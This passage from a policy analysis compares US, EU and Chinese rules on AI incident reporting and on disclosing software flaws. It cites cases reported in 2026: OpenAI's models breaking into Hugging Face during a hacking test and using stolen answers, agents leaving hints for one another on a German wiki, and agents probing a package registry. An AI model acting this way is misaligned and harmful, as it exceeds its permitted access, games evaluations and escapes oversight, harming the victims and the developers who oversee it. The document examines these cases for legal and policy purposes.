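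This method has two weaknesses. A company can delete the promise if it publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days. A court might also decide that a promise about ordinary software flaws has too little to do with catastrophic risk for the law to cover it. Still, a developer that wants others to trust its commitment could use this method without waiting for a new law.

In an early dispute over SB 53, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The Midas Project could not sue, and by December no penalty under SB 53 appeared to have been made public. Until California publishes its first summary, outsiders cannot tell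 how many incidents companies have reported.

### Whether American law covered the Hugging Face breach

The hardest test of these definitions came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, examined whether the three state laws would require a report. They concluded that the answer was arguably no. (Only California's law was actually in force at the time.)

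Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the definition's clause about deception could apply. That clause sets three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt about each.

| Condition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | It got past restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers | It may simply have tried every available route, and public accounts did not establish that it hid anything |
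| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was about hacking a specified target, not about deceiving OpenAI | It did happen during a test of hacking ability |
| The behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Models that can attack a company unaided could do far more harm another time | The losses were limited, and almost any gain in ability adds some risk |

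They considered the last condition the hardest to meet. The law required a report only if the breach met all three. If a lawyer gave each condition a 60% chance, and the three were independent, the chance that the law required a report would be about 22%.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the rule requires the developer to report only if deception has already been established. That seems right, and the rule gives a cautious company's lawyers an easy reason to wait.

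New York's legislature had passed a broader definition in June 2025. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted that definition more easily, although lawyers could still have disputed whether it showed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it brought the law closer to California's.

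Even a compulsory report would have done little for Hugging Face. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Engineers trying to find out how an intruder got in would need much more, and they would not receive the report under the law.

Arnold and Llerena propose incident reporting that covers more events but demands less of developers. Developers would report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, as well as security failures, including those involving unreleased models. They could send a brief notice during the emergency and a full account afterwards. For defenders, the most useful part of the proposal is that governments should be able to pass information about software flaws to the companies at risk.

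Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support a federal law, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned about the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed its role. But Hugging Face might never have learned whose agent was responsible if OpenAI had kept quiet.

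### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

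These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the first major amendment to the Act came into force at about the same time but did not postpone these powers.

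The developer in the invented case would still owe the Commission nothing, because merely finding a flaw is not a serious incident under the Act. A serious incident has to lead to actual harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign.

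The code sets specific deadlines for the incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". Signatories should send a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within fifteen for other serious harm.

The code comes closest to requiring help for outsiders in its list of possible safety measures, which includes releasing a model to vetted users first and offering tools that other people can use to reduce the model's risks. A trusted access programme for hospitals would fit both descriptions. But developers may choose among these examples, so a company that builds better filters instead has not broken the code. A regulator could argue that "reducing" the risk of cyberattacks requires some help for the likely victims, but that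 would stretch the text, which is mainly about the developer's own model.

The Act has already produced reports. EU officials told The Financial Express that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the summer's incidents before the public announcements. OpenAI later filed a formal report on the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal commentary (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), concludes that the Act required that report but may not cover future incidents.

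In September, outside researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit the flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman said OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, and noted that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, had warned that vague definitions lead to inconsistent reporting.

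Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki to leave answers and hints for one another. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed a filing about it, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case.

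The disagreement may come from a single remark. In ABC Color's quotation, the spokesman confirms a report from OpenAI but does not say what it was about. He also declined to give the date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

The Commission has begun to use its other powers. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how developers secure and monitor their models. Arab 48 describes the review of replies from more than 30 companies as a safety and security review, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* links that number to requests about copyright and training data, so the safety inquiry probably involves fewer companies. If the replies are inadequate, officials can evaluate a model themselves.

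No fine appears to have followed by early December. This is unsurprising, because the Commission adopted its detailed procedure for such cases only on 20 July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and, according to The Next Web, the unit that enforces the rules had 36 people when its powers began.

There are some signs that developers have changed their conduct. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission had warned developers only weeks earlier to take reporting seriously, but journalists and current and former AI company employees were also pressing them, so the change can be credited only partly to the law. The Commission's reporting template may also encourage openness. It makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing,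 as *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains.

### A European duty that reaches the maintainer

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act contains the clause that comes closest to what maintainers want, though it does not mention frontier AI developers. The Act covers manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software that companies supply in Europe. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The clause expressly includes open-source components. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer where appropriate.

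This duty starts on 11 December 2027. In the invented case, it would require the developer to tell the volunteer about the flaw and share any patch, if the developer supplies a product containing the library. A desktop app or a downloadable coding tool would normally count as such a product. A model that customers use only through a website is harder to classify, because the Act generally leaves pure online services to other laws.

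The condition produces odd results. If the model finds equally dangerous flaws in two libraries and the developer's desktop app includes only one of those libraries, the developer must report the flaw in that library but may ignore the other, although both put the same hospitals at risk. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, and its products almost certainly don't include all of them.

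The limit makes sense for an ordinary manufacturer, which usually studies only the code it ships. AI developers also search other people's code, which lawmakers had little reason to expect when they finished the Act in 2024. The clause also sets no fixed number of days, so a slow developer could dispute what counts as prompt.

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA. Manufacturers must inform affected users as well.

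Once attackers began exploiting the compression library, every manufacturer that had the library in its product and learned of the attacks would have to report them. Officials might receive hundreds of notices about one flaw. The volunteer would not have to report, and neither would an AI developer whose products do not use the library, even if its model had found the flaw months before. Anyone may report a flaw voluntarily.

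Lawmakers argued for years over the danger of telling governments about unpatched flaws. In October 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that many agencies would gain access to a constantly updated list of them. To address this concern, the final law lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. The rule also covers only flaws that attackers have already used, so a thief would gain less from stealing this list than from stealing a list of flaws that nobody else has found.

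Three months is too short to judge the results. The attacks on MikroTik's routers would have been a good test, but they began at least nine days before the reporting duty took effect. ENISA will need to publish how many reports it receives, how many are duplicates and how quickly warnings reach users. Evidence on whether companies follow the duty to tell maintainers is at least a year away.

### China's 48-hour rule

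China has required companies to report unpatched flaws to the state for longer than any other country. Three government bodies issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. The main duties fall on companies that supply software, hardware or network products in China.

1. A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must check it and assess the danger immediately. If the flaw is in a component that someone else makes, the supplier must immediately tell that maker.
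2. Within two days it must send the details to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The details include the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do.
3. It must fix the flaw promptly and help users to protect themselves.

Researchers and companies that find flaws in other people's products need not report them to the ministry, although the rules encourage it. But nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's supplier. The rules also forbid publishing a flaw before a patch is available unless the finder first consults the supplier and informs the authorities.

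A Chinese AI developer in the invented case could therefore write to a foreign maintainer. It could not send the details to an American coordination centre or a foreign security firm, even if the makers of dozens of other products needed warning. If its own product contained the library, it would also have to tell the ministry within two days, almost certainly before the volunteer maintainer had written a patch.

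A similar case arose within weeks, in November 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that a vast number of programs use to record what they do. Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In December the ministry suspended its cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

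The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that investigated the episode, found that the engineer had followed accepted practice. In its 2022 report, the board also expressed concern that the Chinese rules could give the government time to exploit flaws before defenders could patch them. The episode shows that the rules can have consequences. The maintainers had received the report, so the ministry's objection was to the failure to report the flaw to the ministry itself.

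*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced where the reports go. The ministry's platform shares them with a national response centre, whose partners included the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that spies can see the reports, but not that they have used any particular one. Several foreign suppliers that appeared to take part told WIRED that they had either sent no details of unpatched flaws or sent only information they also gave to others.

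Microsoft went further in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, finding that hackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year and judging that this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. The timing fits, but other groups also carried out many zero-day attacks in that period, and Microsoft could not show what the China-based hackers would have done without the law.

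China's security services also had access to flaws before 2021. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, found that the country's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, tended to publish the most dangerous flaws late. At a Chinese hacking contest in 2018, a researcher demonstrated an attack on the iPhone that somebody then used to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed it. So the 2021 rules probably made the existing supply of flaws larger and more reliable, though it is unknown by how much.

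A clearer drawback emerged in August 2025, when Microsoft confirmed that it had limited what it shares with some members of its programme for warning security companies early about flaws. Members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government would no longer get sample attack code, only a written description when Microsoft released the patch. Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak from the programme had helped Chinese hackers attack its SharePoint software. Chinese security companies, and presumably the hospitals and factories they protect, now get less help because outsiders do not trust where the information will go.

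There is little public evidence about whether the rules got flaws fixed sooner inside China, though they may have, since every supplier has a duty to patch promptly. After five years of compulsory reporting, outsiders have far more reason to worry about the state receiving these reports than proof that defenders benefit. The 48-hour deadline is the worst part of the rules because it gives the state full details when almost nobody else can defend against the flaw, and a Western law that copied only the deadline would create the same problem.

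### Laws that warn the people at risk

There is better evidence on the effects of laws that require companies to tell people about stolen data. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other American states followed over the next few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after adoption and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

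The effect is modest, and data on identity theft are poor because many victims never report it or never learn how it happened. Requiring notices probably helps in two ways. People who receive a notice can cancel a bank card, and companies that want to avoid sending thousands of notices have a reason to protect the data better.

A similar duty would require AI developers to promptly notify any organisation their models had broken into. Unauthorised access would be enough to trigger it, without the argument about catastrophic risk that made the Hugging Face case so uncertain. Existing breach laws cover some such cases, but mostly when an intruder reaches personal information, so they would not cover a model that stole test answers.

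### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main provisions would not require developers to report flaws to maintainers, pay for outside defence or give defenders access to models.

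| Bill | Main approach | Closest connection to outside defenders |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside verifiers check safety frameworks | A verifier could check a promise that a developer had put in its framework |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The wait could give defenders time to prepare, if they had access |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability | A victim could claim for a model's unintended actions |

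Even in its revised form, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Freedman and Hadfield write that under the earlier version, verifiers would judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman is not neutral on this, because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification. The result for a maintainer would depend on what the developer had chosen to promise.

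Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act could help defenders more, but only as a side effect. A developer waiting a month for approval could use the time to let hospitals and software makers test their systems with the new model. If the developer didn't share the model, the wait would delay the danger without helping anyone prepare for it. The bill would do more for defenders if it required developers to report the serious flaws their tests had found before officials could approve a release.

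The SAFE AI Act would affect victims most directly, because it would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim under such a rule. The rule would help a water utility less if a criminal had deliberately used a model to attack its pumps. The proposed evaluators inside each company might see a list of confirmed but unreported flaws, but they would still need to be given the power to pass it on.

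Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after the president signed it. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. By then, open-weight models would probably have caught up with several more generations of frontier models. A duty to report confirmed flaws needs no new agency or test, so Congress could have it start much sooner.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could also act alone. It could borrow the wording of Europe's component clause, which already requires a company to notify the maintainer and hand over any fix. The legislature could apply that duty to every serious flaw that a developer's model finds and a person confirms, whether or not the developer uses the affected code.
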